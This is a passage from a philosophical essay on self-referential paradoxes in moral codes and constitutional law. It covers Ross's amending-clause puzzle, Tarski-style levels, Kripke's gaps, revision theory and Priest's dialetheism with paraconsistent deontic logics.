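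The Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin made a similar reply by distinguishing "momentary constitutions". In line 1, "the constitution" refers to the rules in force before the change, and in line 3 it refers to a different set. Norbert Hoerster, in a 1972 reply to Ross, denied that there was a puzzle. Goldstein rejected the appeal to time, although according to *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* his own solution amounts to the same thing. Hart questioned the inference itself, noting that passing a law "is not a deductive inference", so it is not clear how a principle of logic about premises and conclusions applies to it.

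Ratti objects that Bulygin assumes what he has to prove. Adopting a new clause does not by itself remove the old one, so both may belong to the later constitution and contradict each other. Bulygin's reply works only if the legal system gives priority to later rules or if the new clause expressly repeals the old one. Ratti's objection seems to be about drafting, since the Danes could meet it by adding the words "Section 88 is repealed."

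Suber has a deeper objection. The new clause gets its authority from the old one, and Ross's inference is supposed to represent that transfer. Even if the two clauses are never in force together, they are inconsistent as propositions, so the inference fails. Suber thinks the contradiction is real but that the law can tolerate it.

His objection works only if the propositions leave out the dates. "Amendments before 2030 need 40 per cent" and "Amendments from 2030 onwards need 50 per cent" are consistent, whether we think of them as laws or as timeless propositions. We still have to explain how a clause can confer authority that outlasts it, but this is common in law. A statute, for example, stays in force after the parliament that passed it has dissolved. The French legal philosopher Michel Virally held that the act of making a written law gives it force immediately and permanently, so the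 higher norm that authorised it need not survive.

A legal system could reject Virally's principle, and then Ross would be right. Suppose a law stays in force exactly as long as the law that authorised it, and a repealed law revives if the repealing law lapses, much as in England before 1850, where repealing a repealing Act revived the original Act. If a new amending clause is in force, it repeals the old clause that authorised it, and so it lapses. If the new clause is not in force, the old clause revives and puts the new one back in force. The new clause is therefore in force if and only if it is not. A charter with both rules could not consistently allow people to replace its amending clause, but Denmark has no reason to adopt the first rule.

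### Ross's deeper norm

To explain how section 88 can be replaced, Ross proposed that its authority comes from an unstated norm behind the constitution. This norm requires people to obey the authority that section 88 sets up "until this authority itself points out a successor", then to obey the successor on the same terms, and so on indefinitely. When the Danes replace section 88, the deeper norm, which nobody can change, makes the replacement binding, so section 88 does not change itself.

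Suber objects in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that the only reason to believe in this norm is that Ross's solution needs it. A gap in the law may be a good reason to make a rule, but it is no evidence that the rule already exists. Ratti is more sympathetic to Ross and argues that if the amending rule does not apply to itself, changing it breaks the continuity of the legal order unless some norm of this kind is presupposed. A more concrete candidate is Hart's rule of recognition, the custom by which officials identify what counts as law. Barczentewicz (2019) develops Hart's account and argues that a change that follows such ultimate rules comes from within the legal system, even if nobody had a legal power to make it. But officials can change their customs, and Ross needed a norm that nobody can change.

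The deeper norm avoids the contradiction because it contains the word "until", and the same word would work in section 88. The section could read, "Until people adopt another procedure by procedure 1, they may amend the constitution only by procedure 1." The old and new clauses would then be consistent, and no deeper norm would be needed. Ross could not object that this wording is self-referential, since it mentions procedures and not itself.

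Logic therefore permits a power that applies to itself, and Hart's distinction between two kinds of unlimited power shows that it also permits one that does not. "Self-embracing" power includes the power to limit itself permanently. "Continuing" power is unlimited at every moment, so its holder cannot use it to reduce their own later power. On the traditional view, the British Parliament has continuing power, because it can make or unmake any law but cannot bind its successors. Suber adds that a continuing power can make only trivial changes to itself, such as renumbering the clauses that define it. A country can choose either kind for political reasons.

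A general ban on self-application would be very inconvenient for some institutions. The High Court of Chivalry, which deals with the misuse of coats of arms, had not sat for centuries when Manchester's city council brought a case to it in 1954 against a theatre that was displaying the city's arms. According to Futility Closet, the court first had to rule on whether it still existed. It ruled that it did, and the council won. Under a ban, a higher court would have had to decide, but the highest court in a legal system has no court above it. deRosset (2025), in *Legal Grounds*, goes further and argues that laws contain an element of self-reference, which we have to recognise to explain how a general law helps to make a particular act illegal.

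### Tarski's levels

A ban on self-reference does not even prevent paradox. Max's and Agnes's claims create one, though neither claim refers to itself. Ratti notes that most philosophers now reject Ross's ban. He cites a 1993 result by Stephen Yablo, a paradox with neither self-reference nor a loop of claims that refer to one another.

Imagine an endless series of codes, each consisting only of the claim that every later code is mistaken. Suppose the fifth code is correct. Then the sixth code and all the codes after it are mistaken. But if all the codes after the sixth are mistaken, the sixth is correct. So the fifth code cannot be correct, and the same argument applies to every other code. But if every code is mistaken, then every code after the first is mistaken, which makes the first code correct.

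To exclude such cases, we need to rank the codes. Tarski's answer to the liar paradox was that claims about the truth of sentences in one language belong to a richer language above it. In a moral version, the lowest code contains only claims about conduct. The next code can also judge whether those claims are correct, and each higher code can judge all the codes below it. Yablo's codes don't fit this ranking, because each would have to stand above all the later ones, and a ranking with a lowest level can't go down forever.

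The formal version has a numbered series of words in place of "correct": "correct₁", "correct₂" and so on. Rosenblatt (2014), in *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach*, gives the rule for truth. Adapted to moral claims, it is:

"A" is correctₙ if and only if A, provided that A contains no "correct" with the number n or higher.

The liar sentence "This claim is not correct₁" contains "correct₁", so the rule for "correct₁" does not cover it. It falls under the rule for "correct₂", which implies only that the claim is correct₂ if and only if it is not correct₁, and this is not a contradiction.

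Levels also repair Cephalus's list. Its third rule becomes "Both of the rules above are correct₁". This rule no longer applies to itself, so whether it is correct₂ depends on the rules about honesty and debts. The modest version becomes "At least one of the rules above is mistaken₁". If both rules above it are correct, it is simply mistaken.

The same treatment works for "ought". A code can require₂ people to do whatever they ought₁ to do, as long as the first-level requirements do not use "ought". The sentence D, which is equivalent to "D is not obligatory", contains "obligatory", so this weaker self-endorsement principle does not apply to it, and the proof against self-endorsing codes fails at its first step.

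Critics have complained that the only reason to accept levels is that they block paradoxes. Raclavský answers this complaint for knowledge in *The typing approach to Church-Fitch's knowability paradox and its revenge form* by appealing to how propositions are formed. If a proposition cannot be one of the materials it is built from, then a claim about a collection of propositions must be formed after the propositions in that collection. This seems a better reason than Ross's regress, because it does not depend on how a sentence is worded. It is less persuasive for sentences that refer to one another by name, because a name can refer to a sentence without containing it.

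Levels also fit badly with the way people criticise one another. Kripke made this objection to Tarski using claims about Watergate. Suppose Ana claims that most of what Ben says about debts is mistaken, and Ben claims that most of what Ana says about debts is mistaken. Each one's "mistaken" would need a higher level than the other's, which is impossible. But if Ben has made ten other claims about debts and all of them are right, Ana's claim is clearly mistaken, whatever we think of Ben's claim about her. Two moral traditions that criticise each other are in the same position, and we could not rank either code higher without assuming that it had already won the argument.

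### Two notions that are safe separately but not together

A moral code may need other words for judging claims besides "correct". Many philosophers think that basic moral principles are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. An author who agrees might add the claim "All basic moral principles are necessary, but some true moral claims are not." She now has two notions, truth and necessity, and can try to keep each of them safe with a restriction:

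- "A" is true if and only if A, provided that A does not contain "true".
- If "A" is necessary, then A, provided that A does not contain "necessary".
- From a proof of A, she may conclude that "A" is necessary, provided that A does not contain "necessary".

The first principle is consistent with elementary arithmetic, and so are the other two. Halbach (2006), in *How Not to State the T-Sentences*, proved that all three together are inconsistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H equivalent to

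"H is necessary" is not true.

1. "H is necessary" is true if and only if H is necessary. The principle about truth applies because the sentence "H is necessary" does not contain "true". It contains only the name of a sentence that does.
2. So H holds if and only if H is not necessary.
3. Suppose H is necessary. Then H holds, by the second principle, and so H is not necessary, by step 2. Hence H is not necessary. The second principle applies because H contains "necessary" only inside quotation marks.
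4. By step 2, H holds, and we have now proved it.
5. By the third principle, H is necessary, which contradicts step 3.

This is Montague's paradox again. The restriction on "necessary" does not apply to words inside quotation marks, and the principle about truth lets us remove the quotation marks.

One could extend the restriction to words inside quotation marks, and to words in any other sentence that a claim refers to. Halbach objects that this would be very messy. If a claim mentions "the sentence on the blackboard", whether the principle about truth covers it depends on what is on the blackboard. Excluding both words from all three principles would restore consistency, but the code could then include almost nothing about how truth and necessity are related. No one knows which other words would also have to be excluded.

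In *A Paradox Remains*, Petzolt (2008) found a variant that does not use quotation marks in this way. His examples are necessity and a priori knowledge, but his proof also applies to a code's endorsements. Suppose that, for any claim that does not contain "true", the code endorses the claim if the code's author can prove it, and the claim is true if the code endorses it. Keep the restricted principle about truth, and let P be equivalent to "The code does not endorse P". If P is false, the code endorses P, so P is true. This proves P, so the code endorses it, and P is false. The restriction on "true" does not help, because P does not contain "true" even in quotation marks. Petzolt's two principles about endorsement are consistent by themselves, even without levels, and become inconsistent only when we add the restricted principle about truth.

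Rosenblatt reports that giving each such notion its own series of levels leads to inconsistency whenever two or more of the notions obey restricted versions of the second and third principles in Halbach's proof. A single series for all of them, such as truth₁, necessity₂, knowledge₃, truth₄ and so on, is consistent. But the series could just as well start with knowledge or necessity, and Rosenblatt finds no good reason to prefer any order.

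He recommends using levels only for truth and treating the other notions as operators, so that "A is necessary" becomes "It is necessary that 'A' is true". This works well for "ought". The operator "it ought to be that" led to contradiction when we combined it with an ordinary word for truth, because "R is true" was then equivalent to R even though R contained "true". With levels, that equivalence no longer follows. The code can also state a general principle of self-endorsement, which it could not do with operators alone. The principle is that, for every claim that does not use "true", it ought to be that, if it ought to be that the claim is true, then the claim is true. Of the versions of the ban considered here, this one seems to give up the least.

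### Claims about all codes

Even this version leaves us with an endless series of codes. Suber's *The Dilemma* describes the same problem in law. If the highest rule for changing rules cannot apply to itself, either nobody can lawfully change it or there is a still higher rule, which raises the same question. Suber points out that no judge or legislator has ever appealed to infinitely many rules to justify anything. Ross ended the series one step above the constitution, with a norm that nobody can change, but gave no reason for stopping there.

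The endless series need not trouble us much if we only want moral codes to avoid contradiction. Someone with rules about honesty and debts, and a rule about those rules, needs only two levels, and she can add a third if she ever has to judge the second. The series is a bigger problem for someone who wants her highest standard to have been checked, because wherever she stops, no code has judged the last one.

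Some moral claims are meant to cover everything. A cautious author might write, "Every moral claim, this one included, is open to revision." With levels, she can write that every claim below level 7 is open to revision, and then that every claim below level 8 is, but each version leaves itself out. She can never express her original thought, that she makes no exception for herself.

If the view that no norm may apply to itself is a norm about all norms, it applies to itself and so breaks its own rule. Its defender can make it consistent by exempting it, so that it covers every norm except itself. If norms are instead ranked in levels, and each may apply only to norms at lower levels, the ban has a level too and covers only the norms below it. Each higher level then needs a new ban, and no single norm imposes the ban at every level.

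She could add claims that have no level and that range over all the levels at once. Rosenblatt shows that, for knowledge, this brings contradiction back if the usual principles apply to such claims. Similar reasoning works for "correct", using the claim "This claim is not correct at any level." If it is correct at some level, then it holds, so it is not correct at any level. It is therefore not correct at any level. But that is the claim itself, which we have now proved, so it is correct at every level.

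To avoid this, the defender of levels must deny that the principles about "correct" apply to claims that have no level. "Every code can be judged only by a higher code" is one of those claims, so she can no longer use the principles to call her own view correct.

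## The view that some claims get no verdict

A code that ranks its claims in levels cannot make its most general statements. The alternative is to keep a single word "correct" that applies to any claim in the code, including claims that contain the word. Some claims then get no verdict. Kripke showed how to do this for truth in 1975, and Martin and Woodruff independently published similar ideas the same year.

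### Filling in the verdicts

Kripke's method is a procedure. It starts with no verdicts on claims about correctness, fills in whatever the facts settle, uses those verdicts to fill in more, and repeats this until nothing changes. We can try it on a code of six claims:

- C1: Breaking promises is wrong.
- C2: C1 is correct.
- C3: C1 and C2 are correct.
- C4: C4 is correct.
- C5: C5 is not correct.
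- C6: Every claim in this code is correct.

Take it as settled that breaking promises is wrong. The verdicts on the other claims follow three rules:

- "A is correct" gets the same verdict as A, one stage after A gets it.
- "A is not correct" gets the opposite verdict.
- "All of these claims are correct" becomes correct once every one of them is correct, and mistaken once any of them is mistaken.

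C1 gets its verdict at the start, C2 at the next stage, and C3 at the stage after that. The other three claims never get one. C4 could become correct only if it were already correct. C5 could become correct only if it were already mistaken, and mistaken only if it were already correct. C6 could become correct only if all six claims, including C6, were already correct, and mistaken only if at least one of them were already mistaken.

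The procedure never withdraws a verdict, because settling one claim never changes the verdict on another that is already settled. It must therefore stop eventually, although a code with infinitely many claims may take it past every finite stage. Suppose a code contains the infinite list "C1 is correct", "'C1 is correct' is correct" and so on. A claim that everything on this list is correct gets its verdict only after all the finite stages. Logicians call the stopping point a fixed point. There, A and "A is correct" either have the same verdict or both have none, and the claims with verdicts are the grounded ones.

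The code therefore endorses its ordinary claims one by one but gives no verdict on itself as a whole. Deleting C4 and C5 would not change this, because C6 would still apply to itself. If the code contained a clear mistake, such as "Torture is permissible", C6 would be mistaken too and would get a verdict. A code can condemn itself as a whole in this way but cannot endorse itself. An author who wants an endorsement has to delete C4 and C5 and replace C6 with "Every other claim in this code is correct."

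C4 and C5 lack verdicts for different reasons. If we start the procedure by assuming either that C4 is correct or that it is mistaken, the assumption holds at every stage. Any starting assumption about C5 fails at the first stage. A code's author can therefore settle C4, but not C5, by stipulating a verdict.

### What the gaps preserve

Under Tarski's levels, Ana and Ben could not both claim that most of what the other says about debts is mistaken. Suppose again that Ben has made ten other claims about debts, all of them right. In Kripke's procedure, those ten are enough to make Ana's claim mistaken, whether or not Ben's claim about her is correct. If she has said nothing else about debts, Ben's claim then becomes correct. Neither has to choose a level, because the facts determine the stage at which each claim gets its verdict. If neither had said anything else about debts, neither claim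 would get a verdict.

The cautious author can now write "Every moral claim, this one included, is open to revision." Her sentence gets an ordinary verdict if a claim is open to revision whenever people could change their minds about it.

The rule "You ought to accept a moral claim if and only if it is correct" led to a contradiction about the claim "It is not the case that you ought to accept this claim". This view avoids that contradiction too. If "you ought to accept A" always gets the same verdict as A, the claim gets no verdict.

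The procedure leaves claims without a verdict only where verdicts would depend on one another in a circle or an endless chain. A code's claims about promises and debts keep their usual verdicts, and people can reason about them as before.

### The verdict from outside

C5 never gets a verdict, so it is not one of the correct claims. But C5 is the claim "C5 is not correct," so someone who has seen the procedure finish seems to have a reason to accept it. The code cannot include this conclusion, because counting "C5 is not correct" as correct would mean counting C5 as correct, and the contradiction would return.

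A defender who describes C5 as neither correct nor mistaken accepts a contradiction, because in the six-claim code "C5 is not correct" amounts to the denial of C5 and "C5 is not mistaken" amounts to C5 itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* points out that, in the logic Kripke used, "neither true nor false" is likewise equivalent to "both true and false" when applied to a liar sentence. To stay consistent, a defender has to refuse to accept C5 while also not accepting its denial. Jurors do something similar when they find a defendant not guilty without declaring him innocent.

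Adding a term for "no verdict" to the code does not help either. Someone can then write "This claim is mistaken or has no verdict", which is correct if and only if it is mistaken or has no verdict. We can state that C5 has no verdict only in a richer language, as with Tarski's levels. The encyclopedia's *Self-Reference and Paradox* quotes Kripke's admission that "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

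Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames in effect reply that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the word "true" does not need to express. This seems reasonable for most moral codes. Similarly, a statute book does not have to record which questions the courts have not ruled on. The reply is less convincing for a code that is supposed to judge all of its own claims.

Another reply is to wait until the procedure stops and then count every claim without a verdict as not correct. Ordinary logic then applies again, but C5 holds even though it counts as not correct. An author with the rule "Accept only correct moral claims" would have to reject a claim that, by her own account, holds. More elaborate theories have a similar problem. William Reinhardt and Andrew Bacon observed that any theory in ordinary logic that restricts the truth principle to sentences with some special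 status also proves a sentence that, according to the theory, lacks that status.

Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge thought the outsider's reasoning was sound. On their view, context affects claims about truth, so when the outsider concludes that C5 is not correct, her claim can be correct in a wider sense than the one C5 uses. This explains why the reasoning is persuasive. But to stay consistent, such a view has to restrict phrases like "correct in any context", so it has difficulty with claims about everything, as the levels approach does.

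### Gaps about what to do

A theory of truth can leave a sentence undecided without harming anyone, but people have to act. Suppose a hospital's code permits a surgeon to operate if and only if the ethics committee's ruling is correct. The committee's only ruling is that the regional board's ruling is mistaken, and the board's only ruling is that the committee's ruling is correct. The committee's ruling is then correct if and only if it is mistaken. On this view, that ruling gets no verdict, so neither does "The surgeon may operate." The code therefore gives her no guidance on a choice she has to make.

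A court that cannot establish guilt acquits, and the hospital could likewise let surgeons operate unless the code forbids it. This default has to come from outside the procedure and apply only after the procedure stops. If the code could refer to the default, someone could add the rule "Operating is wrong if and only if the default permits it." Operating would then be wrong if and only if the code did not count it as wrong. The objection therefore shows that a code with gaps needs a default for conduct that the code cannot fully describe. Gaps could still be acceptable, especially since few rules make conduct depend on claims like these.

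### The cost in logic

Kripke's procedure usually relies on a logic devised by Stephen Kleene. In this logic, "A or B" is correct if either part is correct, and has no verdict if neither part is correct and at least one has no verdict. "C5 is correct or C5 is not correct" therefore gets no verdict, though ordinary logic counts every sentence of this form as true. Even "If C5 is correct, then C5 is correct" gets no verdict, because the logic treats "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". The logic has no logical truths, but it does have valid inferences. People can still infer "A is correct" from A, and A from "A is correct", but the code cannot include the general principle that whatever is correct holds.

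The principle "People ought to accept every correct claim in this code" gets no verdict if the code contains C5, unless people ought to accept C5 anyway. One paradoxical sentence can therefore leave a principle without a verdict, even though the principle was meant for claims about promises. The philosopher Hartry Field has added a better "if" to Kripke's framework, under which "if A, then A" always holds, but the result is much more complicated.

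Ordinary logic still works for claims that have verdicts. Ana can argue that she either promised to pay or did not, and that she ought to pay either way. But she cannot always tell whether a claim has a verdict, because this can depend on facts she does not know, as Kripke's Watergate example showed. She may therefore be unsure whether her reasoning is valid until she has settled some of the questions she is reasoning about.

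### Verdicts that keep changing

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory, set out in a 1993 book, keeps ordinary logic but gives up stable verdicts. It starts with any guess about which claims are correct. We then work out which claims would hold if that guess were right, and those claims become the next guess.

If we first guess that none of the six claims is correct, then C1 holds, and so does C5, whose only content is that it is not correct. If we next guess that only C1 and C5 are correct, then C1 and C2 hold but C5 does not. One stage later, C3 also holds and C5 holds again. From then on, C1, C2 and C3 continue to hold, while C5 alternates forever between holding and not holding, much as D, the sentence equivalent to "D is not obligatory", alternated in the endless series of worlds.

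The table compares the results.

| Claim | Kripke's procedure | Revision theory |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Breaking promises is wrong | Correct | Correct |
| C2: C1 is correct | Correct | Correct |
| C3: C1 and C2 are correct | Correct | Correct |
| C4: C4 is correct | No verdict | Keeps the status it had in the initial guess |
| C5: C5 is not correct | No verdict | Alternates for ever |
| C6: Every claim in this code is correct | No verdict | Not correct |

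C6 fails whatever the initial guess. C5 fails at some stage, so C6 fails at the next, and C6 can never pass again because it is one of the claims it is about. C5 therefore makes the code as a whole fail under revision theory. Without C5, the verdict on C6 would depend on the initial guess.

Supporters of revision theory argue that constant change describes the liar better than a gap does, but it helps the surgeon no more than a gap would. If we start by assuming that both rulings are mistaken, the committee's ruling is correct for two stages, mistaken for the next two, and so on. The stages are not moments in time, so she cannot wait for one that permits her to operate.

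Singh and Parmar (2025), in *From Liar Paradox to Incongruent Sets*, suggest replacing a liar sentence with several sentences that do not refer to themselves. Each could be true, but not all of them together. Applying this to requirements would turn a paradoxical rule into a conflict of duties, like that of Sartre's student. The method preserves only the pattern of incompatibility, not the original sentence's truth conditions, so the conflict would not be a translation of the rule. Someone would still have to decide which duty gives way.

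### Paths between worlds that come to an end

In Kripke's procedure, a claim gets a verdict if the chain of claims it depends on ends in facts. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, Laan (2025) finds a similar condition for predicates such as "necessary" while keeping ordinary logic.

In Laan's models, each possible world "sees" some worlds, which may include itself. "A is necessary" holds in a world if and only if A holds in every world it sees. Logicians usually interpret simple sentences first and build up to complex ones. This does not work when "necessary" is a predicate, because "A is necessary" is then a simple sentence containing a name for A, however complex A is.

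One can instead start with the worlds that see no worlds, then move on to the worlds that see only those, and so on. Everything counts as necessary in the first group, because they see no world where a claim could fail. Laan proves that an interpretation exists for every arrangement of the ordinary facts if and only if every path from world to world ends. A loop counts as a path that never ends. With several notions, such as "necessary" and "known", the condition also covers paths that switch between them, so notions that are safe separately can be paradoxical together.

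The theorem also applies to "ought" if we take each world to see the worlds that are acceptable by its standards. But its remedy is much worse for "ought" than for "necessary". In a world that sees nothing, everything ought to be the case, so people ought to keep their promises and ought to break them. The principle that requirements do not conflict rules out such worlds, because it holds only if every world sees some world, possibly itself. Laan adapts McGee's theorem to prove that no interpretation exists when every world sees some world, at least if the numbers are the ordinary ones. The endless series of worlds escaped this result only because of the stipulation that nothing ought to be the case in World 0.

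Laan's result is therefore also a problem for anyone who thinks that what ought to be the case is exactly what holds in all acceptable worlds. That view implies the principle about generalisations, by which infinitely many separate requirements combine into a single requirement. The case of the immortal woman's wine is a reason to reject this principle, and therefore the view.

Another way out is to let some claims get no verdict, so that a world can be acceptable by its own standards without contradiction. Suppose there are two worlds, ours and one that is acceptable by both our standards and its own. Claims about what ought to be the case start with no verdict. "A ought to be the case" then holds once A holds in the acceptable world, and fails once A fails there. D never gets a verdict in either world, so the proof that self-endorsing codes are inconsistent fails at its first step, "it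 ought to be that, if D is obligatory, then D". Self-endorsement does hold for every claim that gets a verdict in the acceptable world, including all ordinary claims about promises and debts. But the general principle "it ought to be that whatever ought to be the case is the case" gets no verdict, because it covers D.

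## The view that a code can live with contradiction

Leaving a claim without a verdict avoids contradiction, but it gives the surgeon no guidance and leaves the general principle of self-endorsement without a verdict too. The opposite response is to accept both verdicts and keep the contradiction from doing harm. Suber takes this view of the law. The philosopher Graham Priest, in *In Contradiction*, goes further and argues that some contradictions are true.

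### Law that rests on acceptance

Ross argued that an amending clause cannot authorise its own replacement, because the inference from the old clause to the new one contradicts its own premise. Suber replies that such replacements are common. He counts 47 US states that have used a constitution's amending clause to change that clause. In *Self-Amendment of State Amendment Clauses*, he notes that a state can also do this indirectly, by using its old clause to adopt a new constitution with a different amending clause. No court has struck down such a change, and nobody has even challenged one as contradictory, though opponents had every reason to look for arguments. Suber concludes that if self-amendment is contradictory, the contradiction is legally irrelevant.

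Suber traces Ross's mistake to the assumption that a law is in force only if someone can derive it from earlier law. On that assumption every law needs an earlier one, and since no legal history is infinite, there could be no law at all. Even with a first set of laws, legislators could add nothing to it, because only what already followed from it could become law.

His alternative, drawn from Hart, is the acceptance model, in which a rule is law because the people it governs accept it and officials act on it. Acceptance can be tacit, and even people who neither know nor care about a law can count as accepting it. A court that settles a basic constitutional question nobody foresaw may gain the authority to do so only afterward, because people go along with the ruling. On a common reading of Hart, acceptance supports one ultimate rule, which determines what else is law, but in Suber's version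 it can support any rule directly.

He compares constitutions to contracts. If two firms sign a contract with a clause that nobody may revoke, they can still agree to drop the clause, because their agreement gave it its force.

This comparison weakens the claim that law tolerates contradiction. Suber notes that the firms can change their contract "without paradox", since the new terms do not get their force from the old ones. If constitutions work the same way, Ross's inference does not describe how a new clause becomes law, and there is no contradiction for the law to tolerate. The example of the 47 states does not settle the matter, because courts would also have left these changes alone if they involved no contradiction. Suber also allows that people who accept self-amendment may reject inconsistent commands that bind them at the same time. A contradictory moral code would be closer to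 such commands, since its claims usually apply all at once.

### Circles that officials break

Suber gives other examples of circularity in law. Suppose an estate is worth 100 dollars and owes 100 dollars each to Ana, Ben and Carl. Because legislators wrote the rules at different times, Ana's claim has priority over Ben's, Ben's over Carl's and Carl's over Ana's. Whoever gets the money, somebody with a better claim goes without. These rules conflict, but they contradict each other only if the law also treats priority as transitive, so that Ana's claim outranks Carl's. Courts have still decided such cases, though in different ways.

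Two insurance policies can also form a circle if each excludes any loss that another policy covers. If both applied, neither would, and if neither applied, both would. Suber describes this as an endless oscillation, but both clauses are satisfied if one policy applies and the other does not, though nothing in the wording determines which one. The same is true of his case of two states whose laws each refer a court to the other's law.

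His case closest to the liar comes from Ohio in 1946, when the state accused a doctor named Jones of performing illegal abortions. On one charge, the only evidence was the patient's testimony. The judge told the jurors that if they found Jones guilty, they had to treat the patient as his accomplice, and that they could not convict on an accomplice's testimony alone. The evidence would be insufficient if they convicted him and sufficient if they acquitted him. The jury convicted, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. But if sufficient evidence permits a conviction without requiring one, the jurors could have followed every instruction by acquitting him.

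These cases show that officials can cope with rules that conflict or fail to settle a question. Suber points out that legal reversals stop when judges and jurors stop, unlike logical reversals, which continue for ever. Most moral codes have no officials who can end an argument. The acceptance model better suits those that do, such as the code of a church with a synod, but even there it explains only which rules the church has. Suber presents Hart's version as an account of what makes something law, not what makes it legitimate. Learning that everyone accepts a ruling doesn't tell a church member whether the synod ruled correctly.

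### Contradictions that are true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) defines a dialetheia as a sentence that is true and whose negation is also true. Dialetheism is the view that dialetheias exist. Dialetheists think the liar argument is a sound proof that L is both true and not true. They point out that attempts to block the argument tend to produce a new paradox, as "This claim is mistaken or has no verdict" did for the view that some claims get no verdict. By accepting the contradiction, they can keep a single word "true" and the whole truth principle, without levels.

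Priest argues that the law produces dialetheias too, but he first distinguishes them from conflicts. Suppose one statute requires car owners to change their number plates on 1 January, and another forbids work on Sundays. When 1 January is a Sunday, an owner has a duty to change the plates and a duty not to. These duties conflict, but they do not contradict each other, because nothing implies that she is free of either. Gueiros Dias, in *Inconsistencies in Law*, likewise divides legal inconsistencies into conflicts and contradictions.

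Priest imagines a constitution in which no woman has the right to vote and every property holder does. These clauses cause no contradiction as long as women cannot own property. Once the law changes to let them, Jan, a woman who owns a house, both has and does not have the right to vote.

Lawyers can try to avoid this result by giving priority to the higher-ranking or later law, or by asking what the legislators intended. Priest agrees that these methods often work, but the two clauses may have the same rank and date, and nobody may know what the legislators intended. A judge must then decide Jan's case on social or political grounds. In his view the judge is making new law, and the old law was contradictory until that decision.

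One could suppose that every law contains a hidden exception, under which it does not apply if it is inconsistent with the rest of the law. Priest replies that no mechanical procedure can detect every inconsistency, so we could not tell what the law was. Worse, if the law contains an unnoticed inconsistency, as it probably does, there would be no law at all.

Most of this reply does not apply to a narrower exception, under which two rules of equal standing that give opposite answers to a case both fail to settle it. All other cases stay as they were, and Jan's right has no verdict until the judge gives one. This explains just as well why the judge has to make new law. The legal examples therefore give less support to dialetheism than the liar does. Priest himself doubts that the law's self-referential puzzles are real contradictions. When a sovereign body passes a law forbidding its own repeal,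 for example, he says it is unclear whether the contradiction is more than apparent.

### One pattern behind the paradoxes

The case for true contradictions in moral codes thus depends on the paradoxes of self-reference. Priest argued in 1994 that these share a structure, which he now calls the inclosure schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in *Self-Reference and Paradox*. It needs a set w, a condition on subsets of w that w itself meets, and an operation δ. For every subset y that meets the condition:

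- δ(y) is not in y.
- δ(y) is in w.

Since w is a subset of itself, we can apply δ to w. The result is not in w, by the first line, and is in w, by the second.

For the liar, w is the set of true sentences, the condition is that the subset y is definable, and δ(y) is the sentence "This sentence is not in y". Suppose y contains just "Snow is white" and "Grass is green". Then δ(y) is true, because it is not one of those two sentences. For any definable set of truths y, if δ(y) were in y, it would be true and so would not be in y. Therefore δ(y) is not in y, which makes it true and puts it in w. When y is the set of all truths, δ(y) is a liar sentence.

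The claim N, "It is not the case that you ought to believe N", fits the schema if we replace the true sentences with the claims you ought to believe. The truth norm then replaces the truth principle used for the liar. Rule 9, "Rule 9 is not in force", does not fit. If w is the set of rules in force, and δ(y) is a rule whose content is that it is not in y, the first condition holds. The second fails, because a rule does not come into force just because its content holds.

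The sentence D, which is equivalent to "D is not obligatory", fits less directly. The first condition fails in our world because an obligatory claim can be false. In the acceptable worlds of a self-endorsing code, every obligatory claim is true, and the argument works there for any set that the code's principles show to contain only obligatory claims.

Priest concludes "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution". On this principle, anyone who accepts the liar's contradiction should also accept those about N and D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who dispute that the schema picks out the right paradoxes. It may be too broad, since Priest argues that it also covers the paradox of the heap, which does not appear to involve self-reference.

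Even if the schema is right, the principle does not favour contradiction over other treatments, because levels and gaps can also apply to every case. It is also unclear whether paradoxes with the same structure need the same solution. For example, giving up half of the truth principle changes what "true" seems to mean, while giving up half of the truth norm for belief means only that nobody is obliged to believe every truth, which many people think anyway.

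### Keeping a contradiction from spreading

Classical logic cannot allow even one true contradiction, because every claim follows from a contradiction. The last step of the argument about Ana and the man with the knife combined "Ana ought to pay or torture is permissible" with the denial that she ought to pay.

A logic is paraconsistent if it does not let everything follow from a contradiction. The usual paraconsistent logics block the last step, which infers the second part of the "or" statement from the falsity of the first. If "Ana ought to pay" is both true and false, the "or" statement is true because its first part is true, so the falsity of that part gives no reason to think the second is true. One can use such a logic without being a dialetheist, for example to reason from a contradictory rulebook until someone repairs it.

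Tolerating contradiction means that a useful inference is no longer valid in general. If Ana ought to pay Ben or Carl, and it is not the case that she ought to pay Ben, we would like to conclude that she ought to pay Carl. *An Inconsistency-Adaptive Deontic Logic for Normative Conflicts* (2013) offers a way to recover much of what we lose. It allows some rules of standard deontic logic only if the claims they rely on do not turn out to behave inconsistently. A conclusion can therefore be withdrawn later if someone discovers a contradiction in the claims behind it.

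A moral code may need to tolerate conflicts as well as contradictions. Priest rejects the principle that requirements never conflict, because it turns every conflict into a contradiction and so multiplies contradictions needlessly. He keeps closure and the idea that two duties combine into one, so he has to deny that "ought" implies "can". He argues that someone who borrows money in good faith and then loses her job still owes it, even though nobody should blame her for failing to pay.

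Coniglio and Peron (2009), in *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm's Paradox*, compare several paraconsistent logics of "ought". In one of them, SDmbC, not every claim follows from a contradiction, but every claim does follow from a conflict. In another, DPI, every claim follows from a conflict only if the claim at issue is marked as one that cannot give rise to conflicts. They also show that, given closure and the rule about theorems, a logic can contain conflicts only if it is paraconsistent. Here and in the table, "contained" means that not everything follows.

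| Logic | A is required and not-A is required | A is required and A is not required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Every claim follows | Every claim follows |
| The same, without the principle that requirements never conflict | Every claim is required | Every claim follows |
| SDmbC, in Coniglio and Peron | Every claim follows | Contained, unless the author marks "A is required" as consistent |
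| DPI, in Coniglio and Peron | Contained, unless the author marks A; then every claim is required | Contained |
| Priest's logic | Contained | Contained |

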